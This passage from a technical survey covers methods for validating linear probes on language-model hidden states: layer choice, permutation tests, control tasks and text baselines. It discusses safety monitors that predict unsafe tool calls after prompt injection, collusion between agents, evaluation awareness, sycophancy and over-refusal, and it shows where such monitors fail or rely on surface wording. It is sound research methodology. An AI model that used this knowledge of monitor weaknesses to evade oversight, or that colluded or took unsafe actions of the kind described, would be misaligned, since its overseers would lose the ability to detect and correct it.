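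Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether hidden states reflect meaning more than wording. They took a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that shared most of its words but differed in meaning, then checked whether the first two had the most similar states. On the harder of two datasets, which changes attributes and relations as well as objects, the first two often did not, even in the upper layers. So a probe whose accuracy peaks in a late layer may still rely on wording.

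### Averaging over tokens

Both of these studies probe each word at its own position. A probe on the last token can read other words' identities only after attention has carried them there, so fading word identity explains early peaks better for a probe that reads the average of all token states than for one that reads only the last token.

At the embedding layer, that average is a bag of words. If a prompt has T tokens with embeddings e₁ to e_T, the probe computes

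w·(e₁ + … + e_T)/T + b = (w·e₁ + … + w·e_T)/T + b

When a probe averages token embeddings, each token contributes a fixed score, regardless of its neighbours or the word order. "Delete the file before you ask me" and "Ask me before you delete the file" would get the same score, apart from differences in capitalisation. Such a probe can still do very well if the training prompts differ in vocabulary. In deeper layers the states also reflect context, and averaging them has advantages. Rizwan and colleagues found that averaged states generally matched paraphrases better than last-token states did.

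Probe accuracy can peak at different layers of the same model depending on whether the probe reads the last token's hidden state or an average across tokens. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes for signs that a prompt is a test separated the prompts best at early to middle depth in five of six models. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the last-token probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.7 only in the earliest layers and was near chance afterwards. Averaged states did separate the prompts in the middle layers, so the signal was still present there but missing from the last token. The researchers suggest that later training may have spread the signal across the prompt's tokens, but they leave the cause open.

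### Later layers prepare the next token

The final layer's output at a position affects only the choice of the next token. When the model processes later tokens, attention in each layer reads the states that earlier positions had on entering that layer, and no layer follows the final one. There is therefore no reason for an action fifty tokens away to be readable from the final layer's output unless it changes what the model writes next. If every response begins "Let me look at the files", the final state can be nearly the same whether or not the agent later deletes them. The middle layers' states at that position can still influence the deletion, because later tokens attend to them.

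If so, late layers should do best when the action starts immediately. Refusals fit this prediction, since many are recognisable from their first words. SafeSwitch's probes for unsafe responses worked best on the last few layers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers improved steadily with depth in Qwen3-1.7B, reaching an AUROC of 0.944 at the deepest layer. Middle layers should do best when the behaviour takes longer to show. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports this pattern for harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models, with results peaking around layers 32 to 48 and declining slightly at the end.

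Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) separated wording from consequences more directly in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*. They built 600 requests, each with a background sentence that made the request sound alarming or innocent and a question that determined whether answering it could do harm. They trained a probe at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using only requests that were either alarming and harmful or innocent-sounding and harmless. They then tested the probes on requests that were alarming but harmless or innocent-sounding but harmful. A probe that relied purely on alarming language would get all of these wrong, while one that detected potential harm would get them right.

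Probes on early layers identified harmful questions poorly. Probes on middle layers were almost perfect, and accuracy fell again in later layers. The poor early result is consistent with those probes having learned the tone of the background sentence. On ordinary test data, where tone and harm agree, the same probes could have scored well, and the accuracy curve would not have shown whether they had learned tone or harm.

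The late decline has at least two possible explanations. Wu and colleagues argue that the model represents the potential harm but does not consistently act on it. On conflicting requests, by their measures, the model answered 60.6% of the harmful questions with innocent backgrounds and refused 26.0% of the harmless ones with alarming backgrounds. Alternatively, the late-layer probes may have learned to detect a coming refusal, because refusal and harm presumably went together in most of the training cases. Such probes would often misclassify conflicting requests because the model often responded to them wrongly. In that case, the decline would reflect the model's response rather than a loss of information about the harm. The labels again describe requests, so this experiment can't show where a later action becomes readable.

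### Nearly flat curves

Noise alone can explain some early peaks. If all 32 layers of a model have the same true AUROC and the measured scores differ only by independent random error, the highest score falls in the first eight layers a quarter of the time. Errors in neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which makes the curve smoother and a chance peak look more convincing.

Probe accuracy often varies little across layers. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), probes for harmful requests exceeded an AUROC of 0.92 from early layers onward in three of four model families. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, two of the three methods fell below 0.80 somewhere between layers 2 and 20 and later recovered. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) compares the middle and last layers of six models as predictors of whether a tool is necessary.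 The middle layer predicted better in four models and the last layer in two, but the difference never exceeded 0.03 AUROC.

Choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy can inflate the reported accuracy only slightly. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the characters in words, puts the inflation at 0.001 to 0.019 compared with choosing the layer on separate data. Shuffled-label tests can correct for it. But even if the peak accuracy is nearly correct, the layer where it occurs may not be meaningful. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* handles this well by also reporting a range of layers that did about as well as the best one. For one of its five labels, the range covers nearly the whole network, so the experimenters draw no conclusion about depth.

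Small procedural choices can determine which layer is reported as the most accurate. *PRISM* resolves ties in favour of the lower layer, which pushes the reported layer earlier. Only two of the 2,560 responses in its validation data for Qwen3.5-9B were unsafe. The chosen layer classified both correctly, but other layers may have too, in which case the choice could have depended on false alarms on safe responses.

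A fixed regularisation penalty can also make accuracy peak in early layers. If hidden states become ten times larger, weights ten times smaller give the same predictions, and the penalty on the squared weights is a hundred times smaller. Hidden states usually grow with depth, and Li and Subramani found individual values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. With few training examples, the weaker penalty would let late-layer probes overfit more than early ones. Rescaling every dimension at each layer, as Jiao and Anderson do, largely removes this effect.

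### The check at layer 0

The correct result for a probe on the last token's embedding can be known in advance. Chat software usually ends every prompt with the same fixed tokens, such as a marker that opens the model's turn. The last token's embedding is then the same for every prompt, unless the model adds position information at this stage and the prompts differ in length. When the embeddings are identical, the probe must give every case the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 and its accuracy equals that of always guessing one class.

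A higher score indicates a leak. The prompts may end in different tokens, or position may reveal their length, which could differ between the classes. The saved "layer 0" may also not be the embedding. Some papers, including *PRISM*, number the outputs of the transformer layers from zero, so their layer 0 comes after one round of attention, where a score above chance is possible.

*MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) found a leak this way. It studied requests to encode a secret, such as a password, which Qwen-7B could fulfil either by writing out the encoded text or by calling a tool. A probe on the last input token separated the two cases with an AUROC of 1.000 at the embedding layer, before the model had computed anything. Matching the last tokens and the secrets between the classes reduced that score to 0.500. With both controls in place, the AUROC still averaged 0.977 across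 the layers after the embedding.

Passing the check rules out a leak through the last token, but not through the rest of the prompt. In Revankar and colleagues' data, the two cases remained almost perfectly separable from the first layer onward. A single attention layer can copy information from earlier words to the last position, so differences in wording elsewhere in the request could still explain the result.

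For averaged states, layer 0 should not be at chance. Its score shows how well vocabulary alone predicts the action, which makes it the baseline for later layers. If the averaged embeddings give an AUROC of 0.88 and the best later layer gives 0.90, most of the probe's success requires no processing by the model.

### What an early peak supports

Published plots of probe accuracy by layer seem to show few early peaks, if any, when the probe predicts a later unsafe action. *PRISM* is the closest match, because its probes read the last prompt token and predict whether the response will contain an unsafe tool call. The best layers were 18 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 21 of 34 in Ministral-3-8B and 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, all past the midpoint. SafeSwitch's best layers were later still, and in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), accuracy for probes of a 70B model's response mode did not level off until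 layer 36. The clearest early peaks, in Nemotron3-49B and in Qwen3.5's prompt-injection probes, are for properties of the prompt.

If an early peak holds up on new scenarios, it supports the conclusion that some cue predicting the action is linearly readable early. It doesn't show that the model decides early. Suppose an agent cleaning up a database skips the backup in 80% of runs when the prompt contains the word "urgent" and in 20% otherwise. It chooses only after inspecting the database, whose condition the prompt doesn't reveal. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, no probe at the end of the prompt can be more than 80% accurate. A probe in layer 2 that detects "urgent" already reaches that limit. In later layers, the hidden state holds more information for predicting the next token, and probe accuracy falls to 76%. Accuracy therefore peaks at layer 2, before the agent has inspected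 the database and made its choice.

Later layers can still use the cue even though probe accuracy declines after the peak. In this example, they use it at later positions, when the agent weighs the urgency against what it has found. A later layer could even cause the decline by reading the cue and then overwriting it.

The urgency cue may also have no effect on the agent's choice. The same accuracy curve would appear if urgent requests tended to involve large databases and the agent skipped the backup only because large databases take too long to copy.

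## Permutation baselines: comparing a probe with shuffled labels

A high probe score means little until we know what the same procedure would score if the hidden states held no information about the label. In theory, that score is an AUROC of 0.5, or 50% accuracy when the two classes are equally common, but in a real experiment it can be higher or lower. Researchers measure it with a *permutation baseline*, in which they repeatedly shuffle the labels, retrain the probe on them, and record the score.

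### Why chance may not be 50%

A probe with more inputs than training examples can fit even random labels. Its expected AUROC on new, unrelated cases is still 0.5, so overfitting alone doesn't raise the held-out score.

When the test set is small, the scores of useless probes vary widely around their average. With 25 test cases in each class, about one useless probe in twenty has an AUROC of 0.64 or more. A researcher who uses the test set to pick the best of several layers or penalties will tend to pick ones that scored well by chance. Near-copies of training cases in the test set raise the average itself, because a probe can match a test case to its near-copy and output the label that copy had in training.

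The reference AUROC can also fall below 0.5. Suppose a dataset has 50 cases of each class, and a researcher holds out one case at a time, trains a probe on the other 99 and pools the 100 predictions. A probe that detects no signal in the states outputs the share of positives in its training data. That share is 49/99 when the held-out case is positive and 50/99 when it is negative. Every positive case then scores below every negative one, so the AUROC is 0.

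### The permutation test

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, examined label shuffling as a general test of whether a classifier has found real structure. Applied to a probe, it runs as follows:

1. Run the whole pipeline with the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases, leaving the hidden states as they are.
3. Repeat every step that uses labels, including the choice of penalty and layer, and score the result against the shuffled labels.
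4. Do steps 2 and 3 m times, and let b be the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + b)/(1 + m)

With m = 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/201, or about 0.005, which occurs when no shuffled score matches or beats the real one. If nine do, p is 10/201, just under 0.05.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1 to both b and m. If labels and states are unrelated, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so the real score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that b or fewer shuffled scores match or beat it is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1).

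The more obvious formula, b/m, produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles, b/m is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5% of the time. The error matters most when someone runs many tests. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, 30,000 genes are each tested with 1,000 shuffles. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had a real effect, and correcting for multiple testing would leave those zeros unchanged. A sweep over many models, layers and labels has the same problem.

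Retraining the probe in step 3 takes a lot of compute. A faster version keeps the trained probe and shuffles only the test labels. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes this version, which tests whether one particular classifier beats chance, from retraining, which tests whether the procedure can learn any classifier that does. The faster version also doesn't correct for any advantage gained by choosing the layer on the test set, since that choice is fixed before the shuffling starts. Retraining is usually practical for linear probes. Testing 32 layers and eight penalties on five folds takes 256,000 fits for 200 shuffles, but the language model doesn't have to run again.

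Different shuffles test different hypotheses, depending on which relationships in the data they preserve. Ojala and Garriga also describe a test that shuffles each feature independently among cases of the same class. This preserves each feature's relation to the label but breaks its relation to the other features, so the test shows whether the classifier uses combinations of features.

### Shuffling by scenario

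The formula assumes that the labels are *exchangeable*, meaning that if labels and states are unrelated, every relabelling the shuffle can produce was as likely as the real one. Data with several rows per scenario usually violate this assumption. If an experiment has ten rewordings of each scenario and the model acts the same way in all ten, the real labels come in blocks of ten, which shuffling row by row almost never produces.

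Suppose the test set has 40 of these scenarios, 20 in each class, and the probe gives all ten versions of a scenario nearly the same score. The test set has 400 rows but only 40 independent observations. If a researcher shuffles the 400 labels separately, the shuffled AUROCs have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and a real AUROC of 0.60 looks highly significant, with p around 0.0003. If the researcher moves each scenario's ten labels together, the standard deviation is about 0.09, and the same AUROC has p around 0.14.

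Shuffling labels by whole scenario also limits how small p can be. Eight scenarios, four in each class, allow only 70 different labellings, so p cannot fall below 1/70, or about 0.014, even with thousands of shuffles.

If a dataset has both labels within each scenario, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the shuffle should randomly swap or keep the two labels in each pair. When there is nothing to find, a valid test's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), a paper on checking Bayesian computations with classifiers, reports that shuffling labels across batches of related examples didn't give that even spread, so it shuffles them within each batch instead.

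The unit to shuffle can be a whole task rather than a scenario. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained a probe on each of 25 reasoning tasks and tested it on the other 24. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes transferred better between tasks of the same type, such as two logic tasks, than between tasks of different types (mean AUROC 0.71 versus 0.65). The 600 results are not independent, because each task contributes to 48 of them, so Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the types among the 25 tasks. None of 100,000 shuffles gave as large a difference, so p is just under 0.00001.

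Group-aware shuffling can also reveal a leak between training and test data. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) studied classifiers that diagnose disease from repeated measurements of the same people, including data from a Parkinson's study. If a person's records fall on both sides of the train-test split, the classifier can learn to identify the person instead of the disease. Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's records the same label, before splitting the data. This removed any real relation between measurements and disease, but the classifier could still identify a person and predict that person's shuffled label. The shuffled AUROCs therefore centred above 0.5, and close to 1 when this effect was strong. When each person's records stayed on one side of the split, the shuffled AUROCs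 centred on 0.5.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues measure the leak by the median of the shuffled scores. For a probe, a median of 0.7 after shuffling labels by scenario would suggest that versions of the same scenario are in both the training and test sets.

An early version of the experiments in *Character Information in Language Models* used random splits of a pool of only about 100 words, so the same words appeared in training and test. A probe on Qwen3-8B identified a word's most frequent letter with 100% accuracy, peaking at layer 2. On new words, its accuracy was 35.8%, compared with 30.9% for always guessing the most common letter. Shuffling the labels by word would have revealed the problem, because a probe that recognises each word can recall a random label as easily as a true one. With a pool of 6,000 words, the probe reached 84.5% on new words against a baseline of 25.6%, so the information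 was present, but the original pool was too small to show it reliably.

### Choosing among layers

If a researcher tests 40 independent layers at the 0.05 level, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Real layers are correlated, so the true probability is lower than 87%, by an amount that depends on the model and the data. Dividing the threshold by 40 would be safe, but it overcorrects when layers are correlated. It also lowers the threshold to 0.00125, which p cannot reach with fewer than 799 shuffles.

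A better remedy is to compare maximum scores. In each shuffled run, the researcher uses the same shuffled labels at every layer, which preserves the correlations between layers, and records only the highest score. The p-value comes from comparing the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. If the layers are near-duplicates, the shuffled maximum barely exceeds a typical layer's shuffled score, so the correction is small. If they are nearly independent, the shuffled maxima are much higher, so the real maximum must be higher to reach significance.

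In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (September 2026) trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to separate correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 500 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. The probes read the last token of the question at every second layer. They were trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested on the other 100 questions in all four styles.

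With shuffled training labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The best layer scored higher, averaging 0.56 over the 16 combinations of model and style and reaching 0.622 for Gemma-3-4B on patient-style questions. Chance alone would produce roughly this average. On 200 test cases, the AUROC of a probe with no predictive power has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 15 such independent probes would average 0.57.

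Mishra and colleagues also used the test questions to pick the best layer for the real labels, so the real scores should be compared with the shuffled best-layer scores, not with 0.488. On textbook questions, the real scores averaged 0.775, well above the shuffled average of 0.54. On clinical shorthand, the averages were 0.63 and 0.58, which is much less convincing. Calculating a p-value would require the best-layer score from each of several hundred shuffles.

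The same study suggests how much choosing the layer freely can raise real scores. On 500 questions from another collection, MMLU-medical, the layer chosen on the original test gave a mean AUROC of 0.653, and choosing a new layer for each model on those questions raised it to 0.669. On a set of 100 harder questions, the gain was larger, from 0.559 to 0.589. Some of the gain may be genuine, since the best layer could differ between collections, but chance can raise scores most when the set is small and the signal is weak.

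The alternative is to choose the layer on data that the final score doesn't use. *Character Information in Language Models* does this for probes that predict facts about a word's spelling from 12 layers of each of 16 models. It splits each task's 800 examples into three folds, with no word in more than one fold. For each test fold, it chooses the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two folds and reports the test fold's accuracy at that layer. The small inflation figures given earlier come from comparing this accuracy with the peak.

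Even this procedure is not fully separate from the test data, as the experimenters acknowledge. The accuracies on the other two folds come from probes trained partly on the test fold. A fully nested version would choose the layer by training on one of those two folds and testing on the other.

Held-out selection gives a fairer estimate of the probe's accuracy. Comparing maxima gives a valid p-value, but the reported maximum is still inflated. A researcher can get both the fairer estimate and a valid p-value by repeating the held-out selection for every shuffle.

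### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomised labels for a different purpose: to test whether a probe that predicts a word's part of speech reads it from the hidden state or has memorised which words are nouns. For their *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label for every occurrence of the word. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising the word and remembering its label. *Selectivity* is the real-task accuracy minus the control-task accuracy. Li and Subramani later measured it for words' dictionary forms.

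They tested two kinds of probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and on an untrained network that processed the same word vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent. For some rows, control accuracy was computed from the reported selectivity.

| Probe | Hidden states | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
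| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Neural network | Untrained network | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| Neural network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network | ELMo, second layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On the first layer, the two probes were equally good at the real task, but the neural network also learned nearly all the random labels. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such a network, didn't help. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the random labels from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its accuracy on the real task stayed at 97.2%.

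The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than the second layer, but the second is more selective with either probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read from that layer.

Control tasks and permutation tests are easy to confuse because both use random labels. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", which leaves out that each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears. In a permutation test with an ordinary row-by-row shuffle, a word's label in the training set doesn't predict its label in the test set, so the held-out score falls to chance. This test measures how high a score luck can produce. In a control task the label carries over, so a linear probe can score 71%, and the task measures how high a probe can score by recognizing words and remembering their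 labels.

A control task is in effect the person-by-person shuffle of Chaibub Neto and colleagues, applied to words instead of people, with the same words in both the training and test data. If no word appeared in both sets, control accuracy would fall to chance too. For probes of later actions, a random label for each scenario is therefore a useful control only if the training and test data share scenarios or something else the probe can recognise.

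Critics have questioned what selectivity measures. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the best possible model for a control task memorises the vocabulary and guesses the most common label for new words. Memorising one label per word isn't enough for real parts of speech, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method with 74.5% accuracy on a control task, about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. The method would have ranked worst in the comparison on selectivity, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that hidden states cannot contain information about random labels. They can in a control task, because the state identifies the word and the word determines the label.

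*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that has to memorise many separate labels needs a long message even if it is accurate. According to the paper, this measure doesn't need the careful tuning of probe size that selectivity does.

Control tasks remain useful when a researcher suspects a specific shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two control tasks based on a token's position in the text. They copied hidden states from a run in which the model reasoned step by step into a run in which it had to answer at once, and labelled each state by whether the resulting answer was correct. States from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by estimating a state's position and predicting the success rate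 at that position.

In the first control, all states at one position get the same random label. In the second, the real labels stay at their positions but move between questions, so each position keeps its success rate. Averaged over the 25 tasks, the AUROCs were:

| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
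| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

So position alone raises the score above 0.5, but it explains only a small part of the real probe's score. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a task about judging causes, where the real probe scored only 0.524, slightly below the first control.

A probe that had only learned to recognise easy questions would still beat the second control. That control shuffles labels between questions separately at each position, which destroys any tendency for some questions to succeed throughout. The controls also reuse the penalty chosen for the real probe, and choosing a new one for them might have raised their scores.

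### Correlated cues pass the test

A small p-value rejects only the hypothesis that the labels and the hidden states are unrelated. The relation can take any form and may be weak. For example, with 5,000 test cases in each class, an AUROC of 0.52 gives p below 0.001.

A probe can beat the shuffled-label baseline without predicting how the agent will respond to an attack. Sinha's original probe mostly detected whether an attack was present. It flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the action, but also all 99 attacked-but-safe runs and 18 of the 40 runs without an attack. On these 280 runs, an ideal attack detector with no information about the agent's response would separate unsafe runs from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.64. AUROCs computed with shuffled labels would have a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the detector would almost certainly get the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles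 allow.

Shuffling labels can't distinguish this detector from one that reads the agent's decision. It breaks the label's link to both the attack and the decision, so both detectors fall to chance. Shuffling labels only among attacked runs would be more informative, because every run would then contain an attack. A probe could still pass by detecting another difference, such as how persuasive the attack was.

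Mishra and colleagues conclude too much from the collapse in their probes' performance under shuffled labels. They take it as confirmation that the probes detect correctness rather than spurious structure in the hidden states, but a probe that measured answer length would also have collapsed. In their rewritten data, correct answers tended to be longer, and a classifier given only the word count had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77. The original exam answers provide better evidence, because word count was almost useless there (0.52) and newly trained probes still averaged 0.653. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole signal, though the probes' score is well below the 0.775 on rewritten textbook questions.

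In the two-bit example, probes on the unused risk bit r and on c, the unused copy of a, would both pass a permutation test on any reasonably large sample. No restricted shuffle would help with c, because c and a agree in every case. The test can't show whether the model uses either bit, because shuffling changes only the researcher's labels.

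## Separating the model's own state from the wording of the prompt

A probe can easily outperform one trained on shuffled labels by using only information about the prompt's wording. A keyword filter could then make similar predictions without access to the model, and the probe's score would be no evidence of how the model arrives at its action.

A probe on the last prompt token has no information that the text lacks, so anyone with enough computing power could match its predictions from the text alone, for example by running the model. Controls can therefore rule out only particular, simpler ways of getting the answer from the text. Researchers mainly use four controls: a text-only classifier, test scenarios from families absent from the training data, the same kind of probe on a different model's hidden states, and pairs of prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in the label.

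### Classifiers that see only the text

This control trains a simple classifier on the same examples and labels as the probe, but gives it the prompt's words instead of hidden states. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical version. It turns each prompt into a list of TF-IDF scores, one per vocabulary word. A word's score is how often it occurs in the prompt, scaled down if most prompts contain it and up if few do. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. The experimenters also tried adding pairs of adjacent words, using sequences of three to five characters, and using only the prompt's length. They chose the character sequences as the baseline because they performed best.

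*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats a probe as evidence of model-internal information only if it beats both always predicting the majority class and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. Some of the paper's baselines also receive the question's category and an annotator's estimate of its difficulty.

How much a probe adds over TF-IDF depends heavily on the label. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF alone reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak attempts, which tend to have distinctive vocabulary. On sentiment, a classifier using hidden states scored 0.97, which was 0.13 above TF-IDF. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that TF-IDF on the responses scored 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe in Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to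 0.08 below it in Llama-3.1-8B.

Probes outperform a classifier based on word statistics more clearly in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). Both were trained on synthetic data, and the word-based classifier did significantly worse on the evaluation datasets. Classifiers that rely on word counts do poorly when the dataset changes because they have no weights for words that never occurred in training.

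Comparing a probe with a weak text classifier can make the probe look better than it is. Sinha's probe for unsafe tool calls, with an AUROC of 0.853, outperformed a naive Bayes classifier of the visible text (0.793) but not TF-IDF with logistic regression (0.855).

The text classifier also needs all the text that the hidden state reflects. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, probes beat a prompt classifier modestly before the model reasoned and substantially afterwards. The paper takes the larger advantage as a sign that the model represents additional information about the decision during reasoning. But the classifier wasn't given the chain of thought that the model had written by then, and one that was might have improved just as much.

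A probe and a text classifier can score equally well while relying on different evidence, since they may be right about different cases. The model may also use the information the probe reads, even when the scores are equal. If an agent deletes files whenever the prompt contains "urgent", a keyword filter will predict the deletions as well as the best possible probe, even though the hidden state holds the information that causes them.

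### Holding out whole families of scenarios

Text classifiers and probes can score higher by recognising scenarios they saw in training. A grouped split prevents this. Sinha used both random and grouped splits for three models, grouping cases by the task the user gave the agent. The table shows AUROCs for predicting an unsafe call among attacked cases.

| Model | Probe, random split | Text, random split | Probe, grouped split | Text, grouped split |
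|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

On Mistral, the text classifier scored 0.05 higher than the hidden-state classifier with random splits, but 0.05 lower with grouped splits. A researcher who used only random splits would have concluded that hidden states predict later actions less well than the text does. In fact, the text classifier's score on those splits came partly from recognising tasks it had seen in training.

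The researcher has to decide what counts as a family, and each choice removes a different shortcut. Sinha also held out each of the attacker's six goals in turn. The probe still scored 0.81 to 0.95 on Qwen, whereas predicting from the attacker's goal alone would have scored at most 0.63. The same logistic probe did worse on new attack templates (0.572) and a new suite of travel tasks (0.684). On these two tests, a simpler probe, which only measures whether a state is closer to the average unsafe case or the average safe one, scored 0.756 and 0.837, and TF-IDF scored 0.794 and 0.717. The tests had only 33 and 15 unsafe cases, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

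Holding out an entire dataset is an even stricter test. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-70B to separate one collection of forbidden questions from ordinary instructions. It correctly classified 99.4% of held-out prompts from the same two sources, but flagged only 0.5% of prompts from HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. It also correctly classified 94.6% of prompts from an unfamiliar harmless collection, so it was labelling almost all unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

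Behavioural labels can hold up better. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) predicts a model's behaviour from the final prompt token, with whole groups of content held out. The AUROC was 0.983 on Llama, 0.938 on Gemma, 0.899 on Mistral and 0.889 on Qwen3. Recognition of familiar content can't explain those scores, but a cue that recurs in every group could, such as a stock phrase shared by all the risky prompts.

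A July 2026 test of collusion probes shows that a grouped split helps little when the label is in the prompt text. The test used 200 prompts from NARCBench-Core, a benchmark in which a language model acts as one of several agents. Half the prompts contained instructions to collude, and half contained instructions to be honest. The researchers trained probes on the last token's hidden state at nine layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.656 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.625 with a grouped split that held out whole scenarios.

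That drop is too small to interpret. Each held-out scenario had four prompts, so its AUROC could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the standard deviation across scenarios was about 0.33. With about 50 scenarios, the average AUROC has a standard error of nearly 0.05.

The label is the more serious problem, because it records which instruction the model received, not whether it colluded. A TF-IDF classifier on the system prompts clearly separated the two conditions, even after the researchers removed the agents' names and cut all the prompts to the same length. Its strongest features were words naming the option that the colluders were supposed to push for, which the honest instructions never mentioned. Even a perfect probe score would therefore not have been evidence of a collusive state. The poor score isn't evidence against one, because the probes mostly failed to recover even the difference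 between the instructions from a single token's state, although that difference was plain in the prompt.

### Reading a different model

Word counts leave out much of what a prompt conveys, such as how ambiguous or difficult it is. A stronger control is to train the same kind of probe on a second model. The researcher runs model B on the same prompts given to model A, then trains a probe on B's hidden states to predict A's actions. B took no part in those actions, so whatever the probe gets right must come from the prompt as B represents it.

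*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) applied this control to models that answer questions about images. Its probes predicted a model's accuracy on each kind of question before the model had solved any. For the effect of image conditions on GLM-4.6V-Flash, predictions from the model's own hidden states had a partial correlation of 0.44 with its actual accuracy, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 for predictions from two other models' states. The advantage of using the model's own states was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.28, so the 0.44 correlation is not by itself good evidence of self-knowledge.

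But the second model can also do well because the two models tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last token of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each as the model to be predicted and as the source of hidden states for predicting the others. On the full test sets, a model's own states had little or no advantage over another model's. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on Gemma could predict Llama's success by detecting whether Gemma itself would answer correctly.

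Ashuach and colleagues removed this shortcut by scoring the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states predicted its success better than the other model's states did in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. This advantage emerged in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which is consistent with the model retrieving facts from its own memory. On mathematics questions, the model's own states had no consistent advantage at any depth.

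The factual result is good evidence that the hidden states contain something specific to each model, though the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The probes were trained on all the questions, including the many on which the models agreed. If a probe on Gemma had learned to detect Gemma's own success, that signal would have given the wrong prediction on every question in the restricted test. Part of the gap may therefore come from errors this signal caused in the other model's probe.

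A cross-model comparison can therefore overstate or understate how much private information a model has about its own behaviour. If model B processes prompts less well than model A, a probe on A will predict A's actions better than a probe on B, even if A has no private information. If B behaves much like A, the probe on B may predict A's actions just as well, even though A does have such information.

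A second model may be enough to detect harm. Jiao and Anderson trained their probe on Qwen3-4B and applied it to transcripts from five other agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, working in real tool environments. On those transcripts it beat the best of three guard models (separate models that label text as safe or unsafe) by more than 24 points of macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the two classes. The probe had no access to the agents' hidden states, so its success can't depend on information found only there.

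### Removing words and matching them

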